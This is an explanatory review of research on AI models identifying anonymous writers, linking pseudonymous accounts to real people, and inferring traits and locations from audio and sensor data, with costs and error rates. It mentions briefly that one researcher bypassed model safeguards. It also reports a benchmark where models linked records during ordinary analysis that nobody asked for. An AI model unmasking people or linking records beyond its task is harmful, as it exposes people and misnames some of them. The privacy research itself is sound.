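A text can be new to a model even though its author is not. Without a list, every name in an answer has to come from the text or from the model's memory, so in effect the candidate pool is the set of people it remembers. On Reddit, the chance of being in that set rises steeply with how much someone posts:

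| User's posts and comments in the same forum over a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The two busiest groups of commenters wrote 31% of the comments but accounted for about 60% of Fable's correct answers. Fable also did better on fiction by better-known writers. It named the writer for 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book-review site Goodreads, and for all 34 stories by people whose books had at least 10,000 ratings there.

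A simpler measure predicted success even better. The researchers gave a model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. They also ran Fable five times on each Reddit comment. It was right all five times for 93% of the 96 comments by users it rated 3, but for only one of the 281 by users it rated 0.

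Familiarity also predicted identification better than posting activity did. Given one Reddit account that Opus identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time. One model's familiarity ratings even predicted which authors another model would identify, presumably because companies train their models on much of the same web text.

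A person can be familiar to a model without being famous or using their real name. Among ICML reviewers, how often Fable identified a person correlated only weakly with their number of citations (0.11), and more strongly with how often their name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text (0.31). Opus gave a rating of at least 1.5 to the accounts behind about a third of the Reddit comments, and most of those accounts presumably belong to people little known outside their forums.

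The near-zero scores for writers who have published almost nothing online are only partly reassuring, because a model cannot name someone who isn't in its training data unless the name is in the text. The test doesn't measure whether the model could recognise such a writer's style if someone gave it samples to compare.

More time to reason can also help a model identify writers it would otherwise miss. Fable's accuracy on 19 slightly familiar accounts rose from 8% to 44% with extra reasoning. On unfamiliar accounts, it scored zero until the highest reasoning setting, where it reached about 8%. Extra reasoning made no real difference for the most familiar accounts, which it already identified about 90% of the time. The 19 accounts are too few for a precise figure, but the results suggest that models retain a little information about many writers that they don't use when answering quickly.

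### Style, subject and self-citation

An author can sometimes be identified without analyzing style. So few people work on some research topics that an expert might guess who wrote an unsigned paper from its subject alone. In 2003, Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost identified authors 40 to 45% of the time using only each paper's citations.

Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's subject explains Opus's ability to name its author. They took 34 recent papers that appeared to be written by people and gave Opus either five keywords, the title and abstract, or the full text.

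| What Opus received | Papers for which it named a co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

The title and abstract were enough to name the authors for about half the papers, so the researchers' conclusion that the full text is necessary is too strong. The extra 23 points from the full text can't all be attributed to style, because a full paper also contains more technical detail and more references to the authors' earlier work. The instructions also differed. In the first two versions, Opus had to name people who work on the problem, and in the third, it had to name the people who wrote the paper.

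The same comparison for peer reviews is more convincing. Opus identified the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time with the full review. Many people are qualified to review any given paper, so its topic alone is weak evidence of who reviewed it.

Some reviewers cite their own papers in their reviews, which can reveal who they are. Fable named 80% of the published reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't. In 82 of the 106 reviews with a self-citation, the citation included the reviewer's name. However, the researchers also report removing reviewers' names from these texts, so it is unclear how many of the 82 names the models saw. Self-citations can't account for most of the result, because about three-quarters of Fable's correct answers came from reviews without one.

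The models cite both style and content in their explanations. For one published review, Fable cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist reading of a long-running debate, and British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing. The debate narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the spelling ruled out most of them. Each clue adds bits of identifying information, just as a postcode and a birthday do when they are combined to identify a person.

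On the ICML reviews, Fable was right more often when its explanation discussed technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it discussed the layout of the review form, probably because it had found no better clues. Explanations can be rationalisations, as they sometimes are when models locate photographs, but the factual claims in these were mostly true. An automated check using web searches supported 96% of the claims it could assess in other models' explanations. Clues in the content also survive a change of wording, which helps explain why paraphrasing a text with another model only partly hides its author.

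Longer texts contain more clues. Fable identified the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had about 30 stories, so these figures are rough. Among the volunteers' private reviews, it named the writer for 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. All the meta-reviews came from two people, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

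### Confident answers and candidate lists

A user can get more reliable answers from a model by ignoring its less confident guesses. Fable's stated confidence was at least 25% for a quarter of the newly published texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. Ignoring the rest would raise precision from 27% to 87% and keep about four-fifths of the correct answers. In the 2012 blog study, a similar gain in precision halved recall.

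Fable was, if anything, underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 17%. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were right.

The 87% applies to this mix of texts, many of them by writers with a substantial public record. Among anonymous complaints by people who have never published anything, the model could seldom produce the right name, so precision would probably fall. Fable might state less confidence in its answers, but the study doesn't test a collection like that. An employer who relied on the 87% to identify a complainant could punish the wrong person.

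Someone who has a list of suspects can do much better. ICML published the names of most of its 2020 reviewers, and Desai and colleagues gave Fable the 3,672 names along with 2,000 of the reviews. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had opted out of the list. Fable identified about 90% of the reviewers who were on it.

Repeated runs rarely changed the outcome. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Its success therefore depends much more on the writer and the text than on chance.

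### Machine authors and imitations

Models can sometimes recognise other models' writing in the same way. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Fable named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of the texts by other companies' models. Familiarity with a model's writing again seems to help. Fable named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, whose writing has had time to spread across the web, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

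The 99.8% is recall, and precision was much lower. Fable was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI, because it also attributed many texts by other companies' models to these two. Some of those models may write like Claude or GPT. Anthropic and US agencies have reported that several Chinese developers trained models on the output of American ones, and similar resemblances appeared in a separate count of common words and punctuation.

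Imitations of human authors can also mislead a model. The researchers had Opus write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only their usernames and forums, and then had it name the author of each comment. Opus had rated 166 of the users as familiar and identified them from real comments. For 45% of them, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the user being imitated. It never did so for the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor identified.

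Opus was judging its own imitations, and nobody tested whether they would fool a person who knew the target. Still, a forger could use a model to write text that the same model would attribute to someone else. So if someone has a motive to frame the supposed writer, a model's answer is weak evidence of authorship, no matter how accurate the model is on genuine texts.

### Vitalik Buterin's challenge

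In mid-2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, revealed that he had once written a document about Ethereum anonymously, and challenged people to find it with AI. crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin challenges AI to unmask his anonymous Ethereum work* describes him as a strong test case because he has published so many blog posts, research notes and technical comments. When that article appeared, nobody had publicly confirmed a match.

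Somebody found the text, and when Buterin announced the winner, he explained that he had written it in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with a language model on his own computer, and corrected the translation by hand. This disguised his prose but not his intellectual habits or his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which the winner's AI had picked up on.

The result fits the finding that models rely on what people say as well as how they phrase it. The conditions were also very favourable. Buterin is the kind of prolific author whom models know well, and the contestants already had his name and the general subject. They had to find a text by a known author rather than work out who wrote a given text, and they could keep guessing until he confirmed an answer. The contest gives no success rate because the numbers of entrants and wrong guesses are unknown. It shows that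 translation can fail to hide a famous author, but not how often it would fail for anyone else.

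## Can an agent link a pseudonymous account to a person?

Buterin's translation hid his prose style but left his ideas recognizable. The facts a writer mentions can also identify them, even to a reader who has never seen their work. Suppose someone posts for years as "quietferret" and mentions, months apart, a move from Lisbon to Toronto, a job in battery research and a doctorate on seabirds. Hardly anyone fits all three descriptions, and a staff page may name the person who does.

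In the tests by Desai and colleagues, a model had only the text and its own memory, so it could rarely name a writer who wasn't in that memory. To link a pseudonymous account to a person, an agent can search the web for records that match the facts in the account. The person doesn't have to be in the model's memory, as long as the records exist. But if the account contains nothing checkable, the agent has little to search for, however distinctive the prose.

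### From Hacker News to a name

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew the users' names because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and they hid direct identifiers from the agent. The agent named the right person for 226 users and the wrong person for 25, and it abstained on nearly all the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%, and the cost was $1 to $4 per target.

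The agent's recall would probably be much lower on ordinary pseudonymous accounts, because the users in this test had linked to their real names and so had little reason to hide other details. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, its recall was between 25% and 52%.

The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, because a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrongly more often about people who reveal less. Even if they are right, precision would fall. Suppose the agent still named the wrong person for 25 out of 338 targets but identified only a tenth as many correctly. It would then make about 23 correct guesses and 25 wrong ones, so precision would drop from 90% to just under 50%. In the Reddit tests, precision was as low as 72%.

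### From a name to a hidden account

A stalker or an employer may already know the person and want to find their account. Lermen and colleagues tested this kind of search by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Their method uses language models to extract clues to identity from ordinary posts and search for similar profiles. The models then compare the best candidates and assign a confidence score to the match.

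| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Language models, search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Language models, search and comparison | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method, adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's work on film ratings, compared people on a fixed list of attributes such as employers and cities. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its recall was only 0.1%, or one person, mainly because it couldn't separate its correct matches from its incorrect ones. The comparison stage seems to have helped the language models with the same problem, since it made the biggest difference where the researchers required the highest precision.

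At 99% precision, the full method made about 445 correct matches and four wrong ones. But finding the confidence cutoff that gives 99% precision requires knowing which matches are correct, and a stalker wouldn't know that. Every person in the test also had an account on the list.

Recall fell slowly as the candidate pool grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, a drop of about two percentage points each time the pool doubled. Lermen and colleagues project a recall of about 45% with a million candidates, but this extrapolates beyond the data.

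### Film fans

The method did much worse when people revealed only their taste in films. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in the site's main film forum to the same users' comments in smaller film forums. They gave the models only the films each user had discussed, when they discussed them, and what they seemed to think of them. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%.

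Nearly half of these users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one shared film and 48.1% for people with ten or more. Forum comments are presumably harder to match than Netflix ratings because people may discuss the same film months apart, and the model has to infer their rating from what they wrote.

Whole comment histories reveal far more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into halves a year apart and searched for each user's later half among 10,000 candidates. The full method linked about a third of the users at 99% precision. The test is a reasonable approximation of someone abandoning an account and opening a new one, but not of someone keeping a second account for things they would never discuss on the first.

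### When most people have no match

In practice, most of the people an attacker searches for may not be in the candidate pool at all. Let *π* be the share of them who are, *r* the recall, *w* the share of people in the pool whom the method links to the wrong profile, and *f* the share of people outside the pool whom it links to anyone. Lermen and colleagues show that

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

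They conclude that the method still reaches 9% recall at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. As with the projections for encrypted chats, the test is too small to support this claim. The claim requires the false-alarm rate, *f*, to be at most about one in a million, but they measured it on about 5,000 people. The result therefore depends on none of those people having produced a false alarm. A single false alarm would raise *f* to one in 5,000 and reduce precision at 9% recall to about 4%.

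### Scientists talking about their work

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent project, and a description of a research project can identify someone even without their name.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li also bypassed the models' safeguards.

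Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the interviews. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, a precision of 82%. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but they also tried more interviews. Their success rate was 27%, close to Li's 25%.

Neither result can be fully verified because the dataset contains no names, so the researchers had to judge each match by how well someone's published work fitted the interview. Li compared details such as methods, timelines and team make-up, and Lermen and colleagues rejected two names that did not match the interviews. Such checks catch many mistakes, but a close colleague on the same project might fit nearly as well as the interviewee.

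Being identified could have consequences for these scientists, because some criticised their collaborators or doubted their own technical skills, and others described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Li suggested that Anthropic withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

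Two later studies went back to the same interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also matched six scientists, but readers can't tell whether they are the same six as Li's because neither study disclosed the names. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. In the first pass, the model gave 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to the published dataset rather than to a person. Wen and Li kept a match only if at least three of four runs named the same person. This filters out lucky guesses, but not mistakes that the agent makes every time.

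Ko and colleagues also used search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They picked 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred, and an agent produced 10 names that fitted public records. Because the researchers chose histories that contained clues, the one-in-four rate can't be applied to AOL's users as a whole.

The researchers had a better check for a set of ChatGPT conversations, because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 users. From 30 conversations, the agent identified one person, who was a member of the group. The agent is very unlikely to have picked someone from such a small group by chance, but the researchers had no record of which member wrote which chat.

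### Interviews with known answers

To get around the missing names, Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had publicly answered questions on Reddit. They tested 15 setups, which differed in the model, how much it reasoned and whether it could search the web. The best five each named the right person for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can run without the developer's service.

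Those scores are generous in two ways. A model could suggest several people, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. The details in the interviews also came from web pages about the person, so the agents were looking for pages that closely matched the text. Real interviewees don't take their answers from their own websites, and many have no website. Wen and Li caution against treating the results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

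The models' stated confidence was useful here, as it was when Fable named authors. Across the six setups with the best-calibrated confidence, between 18% and 45% of all suggestions were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of those the model rated as high-confidence. Kimi K3's high-confidence suggestions still covered about 39% of the interviews.

Averaged across the setups, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's employer, research area and publications are all public and together point to one person, while an actor shares every credit with the rest of the cast.

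### Searching and remembering

Wen and Li's test also shows how much web search helps models identify people. Without search, three open-weight models named the right person for 15% to 28% of the interviews. With search, Kimi K3 looked up the right name in 22% of all the interviews before any search result had mentioned it. In another 19%, it searched for the name only after seeing it in the results. When the researchers reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still named the right person for 81% of the first group, compared with 25% of the second.

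In many successful cases, the agent already suspected who the person was and used the web to check. The models in the Hacker News test had probably trained on the site, so they may have remembered some of its users. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't be the whole explanation because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. But Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps a model name writers it only partly remembers, even without web access, so the improvement is weak evidence against memory. Memory probably explains part of the agents' success, but we can't tell how much from the Hacker News test.

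Finding the right page is the hard part of the search. Once the person's name appeared in the results, the agents identified them 91% of the time, but even the best setup found the name for only 53% of the interviews. Some failures could do harm, because when an agent had seen the right name but chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

### Linking nobody asked for

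An agent may also link records while doing something else. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to test for this. Each case contains two small tables of invented records, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. The data stays the same while the request changes. For example, a user might ask whether customers who write reviews spend more, ask which customers appear in both tables, or ask for one particular customer's anonymous reviews. This table shows how often each model linked the right pair of records:

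| Request | Claude 4.5 | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 92% | 48% | 85% |
| Find a particular person | 98% | 72% | 85% |

The first row is the most interesting, because the user had not asked the model to identify anyone. Linking the records was not essential to the ordinary tasks, although they did require both tables, and an analyst who wants to know whether reviewers spend more would naturally start by matching reviewers to customers. GPT-5 completed 87% of these tasks while linking the records in only 13% of cases, and Claude completed 97%.

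Each table had only ten rows, and the models never had to search the web or attach a real name to anyone. The benchmark shows that some models readily combine records that someone meant to keep apart, but not that they would identify a stranger during an ordinary task.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. They drew 1,000 users from the original data and gave the agents a few of one user's ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong. From two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The classical method found it 56.0% of the time when it allowed for date errors of up to 14 days, and 60.2% when it allowed for 21. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because the dates were off by up to 21 days.

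The advantage nearly disappeared when the number of ratings rose to eight, with GPT-5 scoring 99.0% and the classical method 98.8%. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. The 79.2% also refers to anonymous rows, although the paper calls them identities. The pool of 1,000 was a tiny fraction of the full Netflix data. The main change since 2008 is that the agents needed only general instructions in plain English, while Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm.

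### Texts by the same unknown person

Some methods link anonymous texts to one another without naming anyone. This can still be dangerous, because if a writer carelessly reveals their identity in one text, the linked texts can be traced to them too.

In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used a language model to search tens of thousands of anonymous peer reviews for ones by the same person as a given review. Nine volunteers supplied 25 test cases and reported which of the results they had written. The top five results included another review by the same person in 28% of cases, and the top 20 did in 44%. Random guessing would succeed in 0.03% and 0.13% of cases, respectively.

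The method clearly beats chance, but it succeeded in only seven of 25 cases (28%), so the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 48%. Among blog posts by 1,500 authors, the top five results included a post by the right author 74% of the time. That task was easier, partly because each author had nine other posts to find.

Chatbot conversations can be linked too. Some services forward people's prompts to an AI company without identifying them, but the company still sees the text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils et al., 2026) tested whether the company could recognise its former users by comparing anonymous conversations with older ones from known accounts. The test relied on text similarity and used no agent or outside records.

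In a collection of programmers' chats with coding agents, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known users. There were only about 30 such users, and programmers who return to the same project may be easy to recognise from the project alone. In a much larger collection of general chats, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known users.

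Both figures allow the method to mistake up to 10% of new users for a known user. If an anonymous service had equal numbers of former and new users, at least half of the method's matches would be wrong for the general chats. For the programmers, as many as 83% to 88% of matches could be correct.

Pham and colleagues also had language models re-examine the best matches, but this did not improve results in early experiments. In Lermen and colleagues' test, a similar step raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. The difference may be due to the material, since half of the general chats contained 45 words or fewer from the user, which leaves little room for the kind of facts found in a long posting history.

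### The price of a name

The cost per correct name matters more than the cost per attempt, and it depends on how many of the targets an agent can identify. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per attempt, or between $1.50 and $6 for each Hacker News user it identified. At the same price per attempt, each scientist identified from the interviews would cost roughly $4 to $15, assuming that all nine matches were right. If an agent could identify only one account in 100, each name would cost $100 to $400.

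At these prices, investigating a few people is cheap, but searching a whole platform for the few who can be identified is expensive. Many groups, though, are small enough to search completely. An employer with 500 anonymous comments from a staff forum could try to identify every author for at most $2,000. If the agent guessed wrong as often as it did on Hacker News, it would attribute about 37 of the comments to the wrong person.

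## How much of this can general-purpose models do without special training?

The agents that identify account owners run on publicly available models with no extra training. General-purpose models also give the best published results for photographs, personal facts and authorship, but specialised systems still lead for typing and motion.

| Signal | Source of the best published results | What someone must collect first |
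|---|---|---|
| Sound of typing | Specialised audio software, often with a language model to correct the text | A recording of the typing, plus either labelled recordings of other typing or at least 150 keystrokes of the target's English prose |
| Motion of a phone, laptop or headset | Specialised classifier | Sensor readings from the target's device, plus labelled examples |
| Photographs | General-purpose model, in tests that keep each photographer's other pictures out of the training data | The photograph |
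| Personal facts in text | General-purpose model | The person's posts or chats |
| Authorship of an unsigned text | General-purpose model, if it knows the writer's other work | One text, preferably a few hundred words or more |
| Account linking | General-purpose model with web search or a list of candidates | The account's posts, plus records that name the person |

The split probably has more to do with training data than with difficulty. The web is full of text and captioned photographs, but few people post accelerometer readings with a note of what they were doing. Sound falls in between, because people post huge amounts of it and many general-purpose models now accept it directly, but little of it consists of labelled recordings of typing.

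No one appears to have published a study that gave a general-purpose audio model a raw recording of typing and asked what the person had typed. Park and Maurya used language models only to correct the output of specialised classifiers, and *DECKER* (2026), another study of unfamiliar keyboards, describes earlier work as also using them this way. It is unknown whether a general-purpose model could also identify the keystrokes from the sound.

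### Motion data

Researchers have tested general-purpose models on motion data, but mainly on how well they tell everyday activities apart. *SensingAgents* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of ten people doing seven activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, with phones in their pockets and on the belt, arm and wrist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to name the activity from two seconds of data. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

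| What the model had to work with | Right activity |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings | 30.2% |
| Simplified readings and summary statistics | 50.5% |
| Several agents that wrote their own analysis software | 61.3% |
| Several agents with analysis software designed by experts | 79.5% |

The model could do little with the raw numbers. Much of the improvement came from conventional software that measured things like step rate and passed the results to the agents. Without that software, the last system's accuracy fell to 60.7%.

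Zheng and colleagues report that this system beat a trained classifier by 9.4 points on people who were not in the classifier's training data. But they had trained the classifier on only one person. It was 98.4% accurate for that person and 70.1% for the other nine, and training it on more people would probably have narrowed the gap. The agents also took an average of 55 seconds to classify two seconds of movement. At that rate, classifying one day of someone's movements one piece at a time would take nearly four weeks.

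General-purpose models did even worse in an earlier test by Google researchers. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Gemma 3 minute-by-minute readings from smartwatches and fitness trackers, and asked which of 20 activities the wearer had been doing. Averaged over the activities, Gemini was right 7% of the time and Gemma 5%, the same as guessing. A model trained on 59.7 million hours of sensor data scored 31%. Both general-purpose models are now old, so this result may not hold for current ones.

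By contrast, HARGPT (2024) reported that language models could interpret raw motion data better than trained classifiers, according to the summary in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025). The 50.5% in the table comes from Zheng and colleagues' own version of HARGPT's approach. The two studies used different activities, which may explain part of the disagreement. HARGPT's activities included sleeping and cycling, which are easy to tell apart, while Zheng and colleagues' system confused sitting with standing in nearly a quarter of cases.

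Some designers now avoid giving the language model any raw signals. In *SenseAgent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026), the model reads a short report on the data and chooses which specialised tool to apply. In *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition* (Demirel, Thakkar and colleagues at Apple, 2025), specialised models described 20-second clips in words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose among 12 activities. Gemini was right 60% of the time from descriptions of the sound and 13% of the time from the output of a motion classifier, compared with 8% for guessing. The low score for motion is probably due more to a weak motion classifier than to Gemini.

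None of these studies tested whether a model could recover a PIN or a password, which would require detecting much smaller differences than those between walking and sitting.

### Voices

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that a recording of someone speaking contains their vocal characteristics and the sounds around them as well as their words, so it can expose bystanders too. Specialised classifiers can infer traits such as age, accent and profession from a voice. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) found that profiles built this way remain a privacy risk even though some of the inferred traits are wrong.

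In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose audio models can infer speakers' traits from recordings. They gave 13 models 22,064 clips, mainly from public lectures, and asked about eight traits. The headline result, 92.9% accuracy on gender, is the average for only the nine models that the paper lists as open-source. Most people could identify gender about as well by ear.

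The results for less obvious traits are much weaker. The same nine models averaged 31% on age, 26% on income and 15% on education. One of them, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, scored 61% on income and 58% on education but only 8% on social stratum, which should correlate with both. This inconsistency makes it doubtful that the model can really infer social position from a voice. However, Wang and colleagues also asked the questions with empty audio and found that the model's answers changed when the audio contained a voice.

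They also gave the models transcripts, to check that the speakers' words weren't giving the answers away. Accuracy was well below chance, presumably because the models often gave no usable answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the words didn't reveal the answers.

The four closed models had lower average scores on most traits, partly because they refused more often. GPT-4o-Audio refused to guess anyone's weight and declined 94% of the questions about income, so its scores are a poor measure of what it could infer.

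*The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) reports averages of 81% to 83% over 12 traits for combinations of general-purpose models. But at least some of its test clips came from television dramas, whose writers and actors try to make a character's class and temperament obvious.

### Where a recording was made

Background sounds can reveal a location much as the background of a photograph can. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Sonar Moment*, tested 16 audio models on 1,444 recordings from 72 countries and territories. In one recording, Gemini 3 Pro picked out a call to prayer, seagulls, coastal wind and people speaking French. This table shows some of the results:

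| Model | Mean error | Right country | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,181 km | 51% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,522 km | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2,906 km | 40% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,558 km | 39% | 2% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 4,068 km | 37% | 2% |
| MiMo-Audio (open weights) | 4,853 km | 20% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 9,869 km | 1% | 0% |

Speech helps a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro's mean error was 1,548 km for recordings with speech and 3,727 km for those without. (The paper describes the two kinds as balanced, but its averages imply that about 71% of the recordings contain speech.)

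These scores overstate how well the models would locate ordinary recordings, because Zhang and colleagues kept only clips that seemed possible to locate. They judged this partly by which kinds of sound had helped Gemini 2.5 in a trial run, so the selection may also favour Gemini models. The recordings came from a public website that lists where each was made, so some may have been in the models' training data.

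It is unclear whether specialised systems would do better. The best ones in *Bioacoustic Geolocation* (2025) named the right city for 6% of recordings, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro in Zhang and colleagues' test. But the specialised systems were given only natural sounds, with no speech.

### Newer models and more reasoning

The clearest recent improvement is in identifying who wrote a text, where Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues tested a related task across a longer span of releases. They gave 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026, and asked whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas and which had written the prose. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 91%.

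Models' scores at spotting AI text closely tracked a general index of model ability, with a correlation of 0.94. If identifying people follows the same pattern, developers will keep making models better at it without trying to. But identifying a person is a different task, and the study has no comparable series for authorship.

Progress is less consistent on other tasks. On the fictional profiles in SynthPAI, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by an average of only 2.4 points across eight personal facts, perhaps because GPT-4 already performed close to the level of human readers. In Bellingcat's 2025 test, GPT-5 was worse at locating photographs than an older model. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored below Gemini 2.0 Flash in the table of sound recordings.

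Extra reasoning also helps models name writers who are at least slightly familiar to them. Across all such Reddit accounts, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised accuracy by 11.2 points for Fable 5.2, 15.5 for Opus 5.5 and 9.1 for Gemini 4 Argon.

Reasoning has inconsistent effects on audio tasks. Models with a "thinking" mode were no better at identifying where a recording was made. In the voice test, step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen3-Omni-Flash with accents but made two other models worse at some traits. The sizes of these changes are doubtful, because one reported drop is larger than the score it started from. Zhang and colleagues found that many open models misidentify the language in a recording, and reasoning is unlikely to fix that.

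### Closed and open-weight models

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. The gap looks widest in authorship, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named about a tenth as many of the private conference reviewers as Fable 5.2 did. But it was the only open model in that test, and it scored lowest of the four open models that Desai and colleagues highlight on the AI-or-human task. The best of the four, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got both answers right 63% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2, which suggests a lag of about a year.

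The gap is smaller for photographs, where Kimi K3 placed about 70% as many within a kilometre of their true location as Anthropic's best model did. It almost disappeared in Wen and Li's test on fictional interviews when agents could search the web, presumably because searching makes up for what a model doesn't remember.

### Better than an investigator, or only cheaper?

Lermen and colleagues argue that models find the same clues as a skilled investigator at lower cost. They estimate that an agent does in minutes what could take a person hours.

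Identifying who wrote a text is the best candidate for an ability that models have and people lack. A regular on one forum may recognise another regular's comments, but nobody knows the writing habits of thousands of machine-learning researchers, novelists and Reddit users. Desai and colleagues didn't test people on the same texts, though, so they didn't measure the gap between models and people. For personal facts, the main test on real Reddit profiles could not have shown a model beating a careful reader, because it used careful readers' answers as the answer key.

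Cost can matter even if models are worse than investigators. Suppose an attempt to identify someone costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. For a person to whom the name is worth *v*, the attempt pays off on average if

*v* > *c* / *p*.

Suppose an investigator charges $300 and succeeds half the time, while an agent costs $3 and succeeds a quarter of the time. The investigator is worth hiring only if the name is worth more than $600, but the agent is worth running for any name worth more than $12. The agent therefore puts many more people at risk, even though it fails more often.

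A dissident whom a government badly wants to find was already in danger, because the government could afford an investigator. The danger increases more for someone whom others would pay only $50 to identify, such as a tenant who left a bad review or an employee who complained about a manager.

Large investigations have also needed many people. At three hours per account, investigating 100,000 accounts would take about 150 person-years, and any investigator might refuse or talk to a journalist.

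The formula counts only the attacker's costs, not the harm to people wrongly named, which may be severe. Because the attacker may lose almost nothing from a wrong answer, a cheap method can also produce many false accusations that nobody checks.

It also assumes that the attacker already has the signal. This is often true of posts and photographs, which people publish themselves. But someone who wants to overhear typing usually has to get a microphone near the keyboard or join a call with the person typing, and easier analysis doesn't make either of those easier.

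## Which protections work, and how well?

The most direct protections stop an eavesdropper from recording someone's typing or reading their phone's sensors. People publish posts and photographs on purpose, so protecting those means changing them before posting, or relying on AI developers and the law to limit how others use them.

### Sensors and microphones

In 2016, Mehrnezhad and colleagues used a web page to infer PINs from a phone's motion sensors, which the page could read without permission. Since 2019, Apple has made websites on iPhones ask the user first. Since 2021, Android has limited apps to 200 readings a second unless they declare a special permission, which it grants without asking the user.

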